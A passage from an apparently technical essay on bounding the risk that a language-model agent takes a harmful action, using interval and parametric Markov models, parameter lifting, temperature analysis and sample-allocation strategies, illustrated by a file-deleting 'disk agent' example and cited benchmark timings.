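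In Storm, the user replaces each number in the model with an interval and chooses whether nature works for or against the goal. The tutorial by Volk and colleagues does this for Orchard, a children's board game in which players pick fruit before a raven arrives. With fair dice, the best strategy wins with probability 0.631. The tutorial then widens the probability of each face of the die from 1/6 to the interval from 5/36 to 7/36. The chance of winning falls to 0.432 if nature works against the players and rises to 0.796 if nature helps them. Changing each face's probability by at most 0.028 therefore produces a range of 0.36 in the chance of winning over a game of about 20 rounds. A verifier should expect something similar for an agent that makes 20 decisions, even if every interval is narrow.

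The game has 22,469 states. Without intervals, Storm solved it in 0.015 seconds by ordinary value iteration and in 0.018 seconds by optimistic value iteration. Suilen and colleagues list the optimistic version among several variants that address value iteration's problems with accuracy and convergence. For a model of this size, the more reliable method adds almost no running time.

For interval models, the best comparison comes from Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024), in *IntervalMDP.jl*. Their program can run on a graphics processor, which handles many states at once and also does the sorting within each state in parallel. They tested it on 35 published models, with a limit of 200 steps, on an ordinary desktop computer. Storm was not part of the comparison. These are the times for the largest model, which has tens of millions of transitions:

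| Program | Time |
|---|---|
| bmdp-tool | 6,865 seconds |
| PRISM | 1,235 seconds |
| IntervalMDP.jl, main processor | 372 seconds |
| IntervalMDP.jl, graphics processor | 30 seconds |

The graphics processor is worth using only above about 25,000 transitions, since starting it takes longer than solving a smaller model. Memory can be a tighter limit than time. The largest model required 6.3 gigabytes in PRISM and 4.9 in IntervalMDP.jl. Mathiesen and colleagues also let the user replace ordinary decimal numbers with exact fractions, which removes rounding errors.

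Even the slower of these times are short compared with the time it takes to get the intervals from the language model. Take the stock-market task with 14,551 states, and suppose it has three actions per state, each with ten possible outcomes. With two layers, the model has just under half a million transitions. At the speed PRISM reached on the largest model, solving this one for 200 steps would take at most about half a minute. By the earlier estimate, searching the language model's replies in every state would take about 19 hours, long enough for PRISM to solve the model about 2,000 times. Once the intervals exist, the verifier therefore has time to try many step limits and to narrow one interval at a time to see how much the answer changes.

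## How tight the bound is and how to tighten it

After 9,000 sampled replies, the upper bound on the disk agent's risk was 0.037 per job, almost twice the true risk of 0.02. Before collecting more replies, the verifier should check whether they would tighten the bound.

Part of the excess comes from having too little data. With 90,000 replies and the same frequencies, the bound would fall to about 0.024. But a bound can also be too high because nature is allowed to combine probabilities that never occur together, and more data may not change that. In the earlier example of two wordings, the risk was 0.02 under each, but the ranges covering both gave a bound of 0.039, even though the tester knew every probability exactly.

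The verifier can tell these cases apart before any more testing. It replaces each sampled interval with the one that ten times as many replies would give at the same frequencies, leaves the other intervals unchanged, and solves the model again. If the bound hardly changes, collecting more samples would do little to tighten it.

Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, give a small example in which the intervals allow an impossible combination of probabilities. Random noise pushes a system from one region into one of six. They divide the noise into five equally likely parts and work out where each part can lead. The fifth part always leads to region 5 or region 6, so those regions together have a probability of at least 0.2. But because the fifth part could lead to either one, each region's own lower bound is 0, and the intervals allow both to have probability 0.

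One remedy is to limit the probabilities of groups of regions as well as single regions, but finding nature's choice then requires solving a linear program instead of sorting. Gracia and Lahijanian's other remedy keeps the exact probability of each part of the noise and lets nature choose only which of the possible regions that part leads to. They prove that the resulting bound is at least as tight as one from any choice of group limits, and computing it needs no linear programming.

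The second remedy suits a partial search of a language model's replies, where each unfinished reply has an exact probability and may be able to lead to only some of the actions. Suppose a search has classified 0.95 of the probability as harmless. Unfinished replies with a total probability of 0.01 can only end in deleting file A or file B, and the remaining 0.04 can't end in a deletion. Each deletion then has the interval [0, 0.01], so an interval chain allows a total deletion probability of 0.02. If nature instead chooses which action each unfinished reply leads to, that total can't exceed 0.01.

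### How the range grows with the number of steps

Suppose an agent's chance of causing harm is between 0.0005 and 0.001 at every step. Over 100 steps, its chance of causing harm at least once is between

$$1-0.9995^{100}\approx 0.049 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-0.999^{100}\approx 0.095.$$

This range is about 93 times as wide as the range for a single step, but its upper end is still about twice its lower end. While the total risk is small, it is roughly the risk per step times the number of steps, so both ends grow in nearly the same proportion. With many more steps, both ends approach 1. The range is widest, at 0.25, after about 1,400 steps. After 5,000 steps it is only 0.92 to 0.99, so the risk can be high even when the range is narrow.

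A general theorem limits how far small errors in a chain can change the result. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove that if two chains differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the probability of any event within $k$ steps differs by at most

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k \;\le\; k\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one chain's distribution into the other's. The theorem holds because the two chains can be run side by side so that, at each step, they make the same move with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. They therefore make the same first $k$ moves with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, and the event can turn out differently only in runs where their moves differ. Bian and Abate also show that no smaller bound holds for all chains.

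The simpler bound $k\varepsilon$ becomes useless over long runs. With $\varepsilon = 0.008$ and 200 steps it is 1.6, though two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The exact formula gives 0.80. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the same flaw in a standard result about expected rewards in reinforcement learning. The usual proof adds a new error at every step, so after enough steps the total misplaced probability exceeds 1. They replaced that result with a bound based on how much the two distributions still overlap, and proved it is the best possible.

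If we start from a risk of 0.0005 per step and allow an error of 0.0005, the general bound gives a risk of at most 0.098 over 100 steps, while solving the interval model gives 0.095. The two results are close because all of the uncertain probability leads directly to harm.

For the disk agent, the general bound is much looser than the one from robust value iteration. The intervals from 9,000 replies allow at most 0.008 of the probability to move away from the estimates. Over 20 decisions, the estimated risk is 0.018 and the general bound adds 0.148, for a total of about 0.17, while robust value iteration gives 0.031. The general bound is so high because it allows all of the 0.008 to move to deletion, although the interval for deletion has room for only 0.0014 more. It is mainly useful when nobody knows which actions an error affects, as with an undetected change to a hosted model.

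Without a step limit, the general bound approaches 1 for any nonzero error. A better proof couldn't fix this, because the risk itself can jump from 0 to 1. An agent that never deletes and never finishes has a risk of 0, but if it has a one-in-a-billion chance of deleting at each step, it will eventually delete something. *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (2011) describes a family of chains with this kind of jump, and proves that it can't happen when both models have the same possible transitions.

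### Bacci and Parker's experiments

Bacci and Parker's work on small neural networks that control simulated physical systems is still the closest complete example of this kind of verification. They estimated nothing from samples, so all the looseness in their bounds comes from behaviour that their models allow but the systems themselves can't produce.

In the cruise-control task, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. At each step, the network chooses at random between accelerating and braking, each at 1 metre per second squared. The cars start 3 to 10 metres apart, and the rear car's initial speed is between 26 and 32 metres per second. The unsafe event is the rear car reaching the one in front.

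The program groups the infinitely many combinations of position and speed into regions, beginning with the region of possible starting states, and builds the model as follows:

1. Find the highest and lowest logit of each action over the region by solving an optimisation problem, and convert these limits into probability intervals.
2. If any interval is wider than a chosen threshold, cut the region in two and treat each part separately.
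3. For each part and each action, compute a new region that contains every state the action can lead to.
4. Repeat with the new regions until the step limit.

An extended version of PRISM then solves the interval model for the worst case over both the probabilities and the part of a region the system is in. A region counts as unsafe if any state in it is unsafe, so the result is an upper bound on the true risk from every starting state.

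To decide where to cut, the program evaluates the network at 1,000 random states in the region and picks the action whose probability varies most. For each permitted direction, it finds the cut that best separates high probabilities from low ones, as measured by cross-entropy. It then chooses the best of these cuts, avoiding very thin slices. If the sampled states already prove that an interval is too wide, the program can skip the optimisation, but only the optimisation can prove that an interval is narrow enough. An unlucky sample can therefore lead to an unhelpful cut, but it cannot make the bound wrong.

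Bacci and Parker compared three shapes of region: rectangles, octagons (which also have diagonal edges), and general polyhedra whose edges they chose to follow the policy's behaviour. They also tried merging each new region into an earlier one that contained it. Merging saves time but adds states that the car couldn't have reached at that point. These are the upper bounds on the chance of a crash within seven steps, with the running times in minutes:

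| Widest interval allowed | Merging | Rectangles | Octagons | General polyhedra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | yes | 0.62 (29) | 0.12 (30) | 0.53 (34) |
| 0.33 | yes | 0.084 (85) | 0.078 (60) | 0.47 (70) |
| 0.5 | no | 0.17 (64) | 0.12 (52) | 0.16 (48) |
| 0.33 | no | 0.040 (176) | 0.031 (152) | 0.038 (113) |

The true risk is at most 0.031, the lowest bound, so the bound of 0.62 was at least 0.589 too high. Switching from rectangles to octagons removed most of that excess and added one minute of computing time. More flexible shapes didn't always help, though. With merging, the general polyhedra gave bounds of about 0.5 at both thresholds, and Bacci and Parker suspect that some of these regions were so large that they overlapped the unsafe states.

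Intervals up to 0.33 wide can still give a bound of 0.031, probably because both actions are about equally safe in most states of this task. In such states, a wide interval has little effect on the bound.

In a second task, an agent has to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. From the larger of two starting regions, rectangles with merging gave a bound of 0.63, while octagons took three minutes longer and proved that the agent never fails. The third task, balancing a pole, was harder. The bound was 0.057 over six steps, and finer settings ran past the three-hour limit. In all three tasks, building the model took more time than solving it, as it would for a language-model agent.

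The optimisation step doesn't carry over to language models. It has to account for every unit in the network, and Bacci and Parker's networks had only two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. Their regions also rely on geometry. For example, all speeds from 26 to 32 metres per second form one region, which the program can split at 29. There is no comparable range of wordings between two descriptions of a nearly full disk, so bounds for those two prove nothing about a third. As in Bacci and Parker's work, a verifier can still use samples that take little compute to choose where to refine the model, as long as a sound calculation produces the final bound.

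Later work hasn't removed the main obstacles. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that overestimation still grows with the number of steps and that splitting regions into smaller ones can take exponentially many calls to the verifier. Only three entries in its comparison of methods reason about more than one step. The one entry for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, covers single decisions and isn't ready for use on reinforcement-learning policies. Gracia and Lahijanian's models give tighter bounds without smaller regions, but building them requires knowing how the system responds to each part of the noise.

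### Finding the interval that matters most

For a language-model agent, refinement means more samples, a longer search or a finer set of states, and all of these are expensive. The verifier therefore needs to know which interval to work on. Let $d$ be the disk agent's probability of deleting and $f$ its probability of finishing, so that its risk per job is $r = d/(d+f)$. At the estimates $d = 0.002$ and $f = 0.098$, the slopes are

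$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial d}=\frac{f}{(d+f)^2}=9.8, \qquad \frac{\partial r}{\partial f}=-\frac{d}{(d+f)^2}=-0.2.$$

A small change in the deletion probability moves the risk 49 times as much as an equal change in the finishing probability. The agent makes this decision ten times per job on average, and each time, continuing carries a future risk of 0.02. Moving probability from continuing to deleting replaces that 0.02 with 1, while moving it to finishing replaces it with 0. The slopes are therefore 10 × 0.98 = 9.8 and 10 × (−0.02) = −0.2. In a larger model, the slope at each state is the expected number of visits to that state times the difference in risk between the two actions.

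An interval's effect on the bound depends on its width as well as the slope. The upper end for deletion is 0.0014 above the estimate, which adds about 9.8 × 0.0014 = 0.014 to the risk. The lower end for finishing is 0.007 below its estimate, which adds about 0.2 × 0.007 = 0.0014. Deletion therefore accounts for about ten times as much of the excess as finishing, although its slope is 49 times as steep. These figures are approximations that hold only for small changes, the case that *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems* (2013) analyses. They can guide the testing, but the final bound should come from solving the interval model.

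The benefit of another sample also depends on how many have already been taken. *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (Badings, Junges and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle that crosses five types of terrain and may slip on each. The expected travel time depends most on the chance of slipping on the fourth type, with a slope of 23 compared with 16 for the first. But the fourth type already has 60 samples and the first has only 12. One more sample of the first type is expected to lower the upper bound on the travel time by 2.74 steps, and one more of the fourth by only 0.07. Badings and colleagues therefore compute how the bound changes with the number of samples rather than with the probability.

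They tested this rule on a grid with 100 types of terrain and a drone model with 1,053 unknown quantities. It approached the true answer faster than sampling everything equally, sampling the widest interval, or multiplying each interval's width by the expected number of visits. The rule also adds little computing time. On a model with 20,000 states and 1,000 unknown quantities, computing the bound took 340 seconds and finding the best place to sample took another 3.5.

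The slope doesn't exist at points where two actions are equally dangerous, because a tiny change can then switch which one nature favors. The method also assumes that no transition can disappear, which rules out intervals that start at 0. A verifier can avoid both problems by narrowing one state's intervals at a time and solving the model again.

*Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) also accounts for the cost of testing. In each round, its tool, VERACITY, computes a confidence interval for each requirement and stops if the intervals settle whether the system passes. Otherwise, it divides the next round's budget among the components in proportion to how strongly the undecided requirements depend on each one. A component that costs twice as much to test gets half as many tests for the same share of the budget. If one requirement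 looks likely to fail, VERACITY focuses on it, because a single proven failure ends the verification.

In a worked example, a medical service for patients at home depended on three outside services. VERACITY needed a budget of 55,000 to verify the medical service's requirements, while dividing each round's budget equally took 125,000. VERACITY needed the smaller budget in 70–85% of 33 simulated scenarios for this system, depending on the confidence level. It divides the budget without accounting for how precisely each probability is already known, so it could keep testing the fourth terrain in the example by Badings and colleagues.

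For a language-model agent, the tester chooses which states to sample rather than which actions, since each reply provides information about every action in its state. The compute needed depends mainly on the number of tokens, so states where the agent reasons at length take more to sample. Choosing where to sample after looking at the results brings back the problem of repeated checks, so the tester should either use confidence sequences or plan the sampling with one set of replies and compute the final bound from a fresh set whose size is fixed in advance.

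Once the most important state is known, the remedy depends on why its intervals are wide. If the tester has sampled few replies, it should sample more. If a search left too much probability unexplored, the search should continue, or the tester should sample from the unexplored part. If the state covers situations in which the agent behaves differently, the verifier should split the state, because more sampling or searching won't help.

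Suppose the disk agent deletes with probability 0.0001 when cleaning up log files and 0.004 when cleaning up documents, and finishes with probability 0.098 in both cases. If one state covers both, it needs the interval [0.0001, 0.004], which gives an upper bound of 0.039 on the risk per job. If each job involves only one kind of file, we can add the kind to the state. The risk is then 0.001 for log files and 0.039 for documents. If one job in ten involves documents, the average risk is 0.0048, which is within the limit of 0.01. The operator can also see from the split which jobs need a filter or an approval step.

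### Testing whole runs instead

A tester could skip the model, run the agent from start to finish many times, and count the harmful runs. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 1%, the tester needs 299 independent runs without harm. If each run has 100 steps, the 299 runs take 29,900 steps.

Suppose that every run passes through the same 100 states, once each, and the tester wants to prove the same thing by bounding each state separately. The tester must then show that the chance of harm in each state is at most about 0.0001. With the 5% error divided among 100 bounds, the tester needs about 76,000 harmless replies per state, or 7.6 million in total. That is about 250 times as many replies as testing whole runs takes.

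The difference comes from how the tester combines the evidence. If the tester counts harmful runs, the 299 harmless runs bound the risk per run at 0.01. The same runs also provide 299 replies in each state, which limit the chance of harm in that state to about 0.025. An interval chain allows that chance to be 0.025 in all 100 states at once, so it only bounds the risk per run at 0.92. Any one state could plausibly have a 0.025 chance of harm, but if all 100 did, 299 harmless runs in a row would be practically impossible.

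The advantage shifts to testing each state separately when harm requires several errors in a row. Suppose an agent must choose the wrong folder, then ignore a warning, and then confirm the deletion. If the probability of each error is at most 0.01, the risk is at most $0.01^3$, or one in a million. If the tester divides the 5% error among the three bounds, they need 408 error-free replies in each of the three states, about 1,200 in total. Proving the same bound with whole runs would take about three million runs without harm.

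This saving depends on assumptions that whole-run testing doesn't need. The model must include every route to harm. If a fault in a tool deletes the file directly in one run out of 100,000, the real risk is at least ten times the bound. The limit of 0.01 on each error must also hold after every history that can lead to that state. An agent that has chosen the wrong folder may be misreading the whole situation, and so be more likely to ignore the warning too. The tester must therefore sample replies in the second state using prompts like those the agent sees after a real mistake, and will usually have to construct them because such mistakes are rare. The bound also rises with the number of attempts, to one in 10,000 if the agent gets 100 chances per job to make the three errors.

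Here too, the tester should plan larger samples that allow a few errors. If each error has a probability of 0.005, half the limit, the chance of seeing none in all three sets of 408 replies is about 0.2%.

Whole runs can still expose a faulty model. If the risk is at most one in a million, the chance of any harm in 1,000 runs is at most 0.001, so one harmful run would be strong evidence that the model is wrong. But 1,000 harmless runs would show only that the risk is below about 0.003, which is 3,000 times the bound.

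## Parametric models for probabilities that move together

Raising the temperature makes the disk agent more likely to delete, but also more likely to finish. An interval chain records only the range of each probability, not the fact that the two rise together. For temperatures from 0.7 to 1, the deletion probability lies between 0.00016 and 0.002 and the finishing probability between 0.040 and 0.098. The chain's worst case combines 0.002 with 0.040, for a risk of 0.047 per job, although the risk at any single temperature in this range is at most 0.02. A new system prompt or model version also changes many probabilities at once.

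A parametric Markov chain links transition probabilities that change together by writing them as formulas in one or more shared unknowns, called parameters. Fixing a value for each parameter gives an ordinary Markov chain. The verifier chooses a range for each parameter and looks for the highest chance of harm over all the values in those ranges.

Suppose an agent picks the shorter of two options with probability $p$ in every state, where $p$ lies in [0.3, 0.6]. Harm requires the shorter option first (skipping a backup) and then the longer one (emptying a whole folder instead of removing one file). With independent intervals, the first choice has a probability in [0.3, 0.6] and the second in [0.4, 0.7], so the chance of harm lies in [0.12, 0.42]. With a shared parameter, the chance of harm is $p(1-p)$, which lies in [0.21, 0.25], with its minimum at $p = 0.3$ and its maximum at $p = 0.5$.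 Reaching 0.42 would require $p = 0.6$ for the first choice and $p = 0.3$ for the second, which a shared parameter rules out.

Junges, Katoen and colleagues say in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) that interval models are often too pessimistic for this reason. Their example is a coin whose chance of heads is unknown. An interval model lets that chance depend on what the person tossing the coin remembers.

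### Risk as a ratio of polynomials

In a parametric chain, the probability of reaching an unsafe state is a formula in the parameters, called the solution function. Suppose an agent proposes a deletion with probability $x$ and otherwise ends the job. After a proposal, it withdraws the deletion and starts again with probability $y$, and otherwise carries it out. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) solves a chain with this structure by state elimination, which removes one state at a time.

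First, the program removes the review state and connects the states on either side of it. From the start, the agent now deletes with probability $x(1-y)$, returns to the start with probability $xy$, and ends the job with probability $1-x$. The program then removes the loop. Since the agent can't stay in it forever, the program divides the other probabilities by $1-xy$, and the chance of a deletion is

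$$r = \frac{x(1-y)}{1-xy}.$$

If the transition probabilities are polynomials, repeating these two steps always produces a ratio of polynomials. The denominator comes from the loops, so a chain without loops, or a query with a step limit, gives an ordinary polynomial.

The verifier can evaluate this formula at any parameter value without solving the chain again. With one parameter, it can also find the maximum by comparing the formula's values at the ends of the range and at the points where the derivative is zero. But the formula can be very large. If an agent avoids harm only by making $n$ separate choices correctly, and the $i$-th goes wrong with probability $x_i$, it avoids harm with probability $(1-x_1)(1-x_2)\cdots(1-x_n)$. Multiplied out, this has $2^n$ terms, which is over a million for 20 choices.

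In general, the time needed to compute the formula grows exponentially with the number of parameters but only polynomially with the number of states. Jansen and colleagues report a circuit model with about 300,000 states whose formula had 4,640 terms and took about 90 seconds to compute. The formula for a network with 200 parameters had about 7.5 million terms and took about 400 seconds. Finding the formula's maximum is a separate problem, and exact solvers for polynomial inequalities don't scale beyond a few parameters.

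Better software can't remove this difficulty entirely. Computing the worst case of an interval chain takes polynomial time. For a parametric chain, Junges and colleagues proved that deciding whether some parameter values bring the risk up to a given limit is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many unknowns has a real root. This holds even for chains without loops whose probabilities all have the form $p$ or $1-p$. If the number of parameters is fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. A chain with one temperature shared by a million states is therefore much easier to check, in theory, than a chain with a separate parameter for each of a hundred tools.

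### Parameter lifting

Parameter lifting avoids the large formula by going back to independent ranges. It gives every state its own copy of the parameter and lets nature choose either end of the range in each state, so an ordinary model checker can solve the result. If the bound is too high, the program splits the range and solves each part separately, which reduces the error from treating the states as independent. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016) introduced the method, which handled models with millions of states and thousands of parametric transitions.

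In the two-choice example, the first bound is [0.12, 0.42]. Splitting at 0.45 gives two smaller problems:

| Range of $p$ | First choice | Second choice | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.45 | [0.3, 0.45] | [0.55, 0.7] | [0.165, 0.315] |
| 0.45 to 0.6 | [0.45, 0.6] | [0.4, 0.55] | [0.18, 0.33] |

The true $p$ is in one of the two parts, so the chance of harm lies in [0.165, 0.33]. Nature can still use different values of $p$ for the two choices, but now they differ by at most 0.15. Fifteen equal parts lower the upper bound to 0.26. Ten parts are enough for this bound if those near 0.5, where the risk is highest, are narrower than the rest.

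The number of parts grows quickly with the number of parameters. Halving the range of each of 15 parameters gives 32,768 parts, and Jansen and colleagues put the practical limit at about 15 parameters unless the dependence between states matters little. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019) explains that Storm builds the lifted model once and then only replaces the numbers, so each part takes little work to set up. Storm can calculate the final verdict with exact fractions.

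Lifting can be slow even with one parameter. On a protocol with 33 states, it settled 64% of the parameter's range within milliseconds but only another 2% in the rest of an hour, while an exact solver settled at least 99% in 15 seconds. On a circuit with two parameters and 178 states, lifting was faster than the exact solver.

A newer version of parameter lifting combines the choices that share a parameter before it drops the constraint that the parameter has the same value in each. Heck, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Parameter Lifting*, call this a big-step transformation. In the two-choice example, it replaces the two transitions with one of probability $p(1-p)$, whose range is [0.21, 0.25], so no splitting is needed. Their example adds a third choice with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7. The true maximum risk is 0.175, but the first interval bound is 0.294. Proving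 that the risk is below 0.2 takes at least six interval chains with splitting alone, and one after the transformation.

In the experiments, the transformation never increased the number of parts. With it, the program solved a model with 100 parameters in a single part within two seconds, while without it the program ran out of time after an hour on the same kind of model with five parameters. Sometimes, though, computing the combined formulas took longer than the splitting it saved.

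Heck and colleagues also replaced the choice between two ends with full intervals. This matters for agents with many actions in one state, because the older method needs a separate option for every combination of ends. In a test with 23 possible next states, the older method took 126 seconds, and with 24 it ran out of memory. The interval method took under a second with 32. On problems both methods could solve, the interval method was about 1.5 times slower on average.

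### Monotonicity and derivatives

If the risk always rises as a parameter rises, the worst case is at the upper end of the parameter's range, and the verifier has to solve only one ordinary chain. Three values can be enough to show that the risk neither always rises nor always falls, as in the two-choice example, where it is 0.21, 0.25 and 0.24 at $p = 0.3$, 0.5 and 0.6.

Proving monotonicity is at least as hard as verification itself, so Spel, Junges and Katoen (2019), in *Are Parametric Markov Chains Monotonic?*, use a test that may end without an answer. They use the chain's structure to look for states that are always at least as dangerous as others. If raising the parameter moves probability toward the more dangerous next state wherever the parameter appears, the overall risk also rises. The two-choice example fails this test because a higher $p$ makes the first dangerous choice more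 likely and the second less likely. When the test succeeds, it can make the search for parameter values up to ten times faster. Engelen, Pérez and Rao (2025), in *Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains*, speed up both this test and parameter lifting by first merging states that have the same risk for all parameter values.

The derivative of the risk with respect to $p$ is the sum of the separate effects. By the earlier rule, each state where the parameter appears contributes its expected visits times the difference in risk. The first choice contributes $1-p$ and the second $-p$, so the slope is $1-2p$. At $p = 0.5$, the two effects are large but cancel, so a small change in $p$ hardly changes the risk. Badings and colleagues compute such slopes for models with over a million states and thousands of parameters, and can find the parameters with the largest slopes without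 computing every slope.

For models too large to store, Gall, Hasuo and Seiller (2026), in *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains*, estimate the slope from simulated runs. Let $X$ be 1 if a run ends in harm and 0 otherwise, and let $P_i$ be the probability of the transition that the run took at step $i$. Then

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial p} = \mathbb{E}\Big[X \sum_i \frac{\partial \ln P_i}{\partial p}\Big].$$

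In the two-choice example, a harmful run contributes $1/p - 1/(1-p)$ and occurs with probability $p(1-p)$, so the average is again $1-2p$. The method never builds the whole chain, and the formulas must be differentiable but need not be polynomial.

On synthetic models with up to 260,000 states and 100 parameters, the time to estimate slopes by simulation depended mainly on how long each run took. An exact solver took more than 200 seconds on the largest models. With 100,000 runs, the estimated slopes differed from the exact ones by about 5%. In the search for good parameter values, using as few as 10 to 100 runs per step gave the fastest early progress, because many approximate steps improved the values more than a few exact steps did.

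The method is less efficient when harm is rare, because harmless runs contribute nothing. For the disk agent, only one run in fifty carries information about the slope. Gall and colleagues also tried choosing each next state with equal probability and using weights to correct for this. With very few runs, this was sometimes slightly more accurate, presumably because it reached rare but important paths sooner. However, its accuracy soon stopped improving.

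Following the slope upward finds a parameter value with a high risk, which proves that the worst case is at least that bad. The search may stop at a local peak, though, so another value could be worse. In experiments by Heck and colleagues, a gradient search first found the best value it could, and parameter lifting then proved that no other value in the range beat it by more than 0.00001.

### Temperature as a parameter

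Temperature is the most natural parameter of a language model, because the softmax formula gives its exact effect on each token's probability. But temperature appears inside an exponential, and most of these methods are designed for polynomials.

One solution is a change of variable. Suppose all the logits are multiples of some unit $u$, and the logit of token $i$ is $m_i$ units below the highest. With $x = e^{-u/T}$, the probability of the token becomes

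$$q_i = \frac{x^{m_i}}{\sum_j x^{m_j}},$$

which is a ratio of polynomials in $x$. For BF16 logits with the rounding step of 0.125 from the earlier example, a temperature between 0.7 and 1 corresponds to an $x$ between about 0.836 and 0.882. The drawback is the size of the exponents. A logit gap of 6 becomes $x^{48}$, and a command of several tokens multiplies such terms together.

The other solution is to enclose the exponentials in intervals. The proof behind parameter lifting requires only that the intervals contain every value the probabilities can take, so it doesn't matter that the formulas aren't polynomials. With $\beta = 1/T$ and $\bar z = \sum_j q_j z_j$ for the average logit,

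$$\frac{dq_i}{d\beta} = q_i\,(z_i - \bar z).$$

A token's probability rises with $\beta$ while its logit is above the average and falls once its logit is below the average. The average rises with $\beta$, so each probability has at most one peak. Over a temperature range, a probability is therefore lowest at one end and highest at an end or at the peak. For the disk agent, the range from 0.7 to 1 gives the risk bound of 0.047 from the start of this section. Splitting the range at 0.85 lowers the bound to 0.028. The true maximum is 0.02.

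A third option is to let nature choose a temperature separately in each state. Suilen and colleagues distinguish models whose probabilities depend on one another only within a state from those with dependence between states. Robust value iteration still works for the first kind, and each step only requires finding the worst temperature for one state. For the disk agent, this gives 0.02 without splitting, because all its decisions happen in the same state. It would not help with the two-choice example, where the dependence is between states.

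The disk agent's exact risk also has a simple formula. Finishing is 49 times as likely as deleting at temperature 1, so at temperature $T$ the risk is

$$r(T) = \frac{1}{1+49^{1/T}}.$$

This rises with the temperature, so its value at one temperature is an upper bound for every lower temperature. It stays below 0.01 up to about $T = 0.84$. Other agents may behave differently. In a given state, a higher temperature increases the risk if the less likely actions tend to be more dangerous, and decreases it if the most likely action is the dangerous one.

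Cut-offs can make the risk jump as the temperature changes. With top-p at 0.99, applied after the temperature, the disk agent never deletes at temperatures up to about 1.38, because continuing and finishing together have a probability of at least 0.99. Just above that, deletion is permitted and has a probability of 0.01, so the risk per job jumps from 0 to about 0.057. A verifier has to split the temperature range at every such point.

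These formulas also need the logits. A tester who has only sampled replies at temperature 1 can't simply convert the counts to another temperature, since each action's probability is a sum over many strings and the model rescales the probabilities after every token.

### Parameters fitted to data

No known formula connects the wording of a system prompt or a change of model version to the action probabilities. Someone has to propose one, and a wrong formula can give a bound that is too low.

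*The 4/δ Bound* (2025) makes a strong assumption of this kind. It considers a language model that repeatedly revises a proof or program until a verifier accepts it, and describes the model's ability by a single number $\delta$, the chance of reducing the errors at a step. It assumes that $\delta$ stays constant throughout the process. This simplifies the analysis, but it doesn't fit the agents in Mittal's tests, which became less accurate as their runs went on.

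A verifier can keep a fitted formula and put an interval around its error. If the two probabilities in the earlier example are known only to be within 0.02 of $p$ and $1-p$, the chance of harm is at most $0.52^2$, or about 0.27, which is far below the plain intervals' bound of 0.42. If the error could be as large as 0.15, the upper bound would be $0.65^2$, or about 0.42, and the shared parameter would no longer improve on the plain intervals.

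For rare actions, fitting the logits makes more sense. A tester might assume that each prompt style has a "boldness" $\theta$, which shifts the logit of deletion in state $s$ by $b_s\theta$. If the true logits can differ from this formula by 0.3, the odds of each deletion may be 35% higher than predicted. If harm requires three rare errors in a row, each with the same margin, the risk may be about 2.5 times as high as predicted. The margin must also hold for styles not used to fit the formula, so the tester needs to check it on fresh styles. The tester can avoid the formula by treating each sampled style as one parameter value and solving its chain directly, as described earlier.

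Model versions are even less suited to a continuous parameter. A third version's behavior can't be inferred from measurements of two others, because it need not lie between them. Optional paragraphs in a system prompt don't suit a continuous parameter either, but they can at least be on/off parameters. Heck and colleagues tested a power-management model with 16 on/off parameters and two continuous ones. By ruling out many combinations at once, their program verified all 65,536 in 0.62 seconds, while checking them one by one took 699 seconds. This would only help an agent's operator who already knew the action probabilities for every combination of paragraphs, and measuring those takes most of the effort.

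I would therefore use plain intervals whenever nobody can justify the dependence. If the second choice in the example isn't tied to the first, the chance of harm could be 0.42, while the parametric model's upper bound is only 0.25. The interval bound of 0.42 is valid either way, provided the intervals are right. Solving both models is still useful, because the difference between the bounds shows how much the operator could gain by establishing the dependence.

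### When the correlation is unknown

Solko-Breslin and colleagues handle dependence without proposing a formula for it. In their main example, an agent redacts private information from file A, combines the result with file B and sends it to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B is sensitive with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The message leaks private information if A is sensitive and the redaction fails, or if B is sensitive.

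If the three facts are independent, the chance of a leak is $0.09 + 0.2 - 0.018 = 0.272$. But the redaction might fail only on sensitive files, so the chance of a leak from A could be as high as 0.1. If the leaks from A and B also never coincide, the total is 0.3. A rule that blocks actions with a risk of 0.3 or more would allow the message if the facts are independent but block it if the total is 0.3.

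A linear program finds this worst case in general. Let $w$ be one complete assignment of true or false to all the facts, and let $\mu(w)$ be its unknown probability. If fact $f$ has a probability between $\ell_f$ and $u_f$, the program solves

$$\max_{\mu\ge 0}\ \sum_{w\ \text{unsafe}}\mu(w) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell_f \le \sum_{w:\,f\ \text{true}}\mu(w) \le u_f, \qquad \sum_w \mu(w)=1.$$

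The three facts in the example have eight assignments, and each new fact doubles the number. For real-time use, the researchers keep only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. This gives a semidefinite program whose size is polynomial in the number of facts. Its answer is an upper bound that can exceed the exact worst case. The user can also state that two facts are independent, or that they tend to occur together or apart, which may lower the bound.

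The tests used 197 recorded command-line tasks from a benchmark called Intercode and 377 agent runs from another called ATBench, with randomly generated probabilities for sensitive files and failed redactions. To compute the exact worst case for comparison, the researchers left out tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules. These are the shares of violations that each method blocked on Intercode:

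| Risk threshold | Simulation, random values in each interval | Simulation, upper ends | Semidefinite program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.600 | 0.958 | 1.000 |
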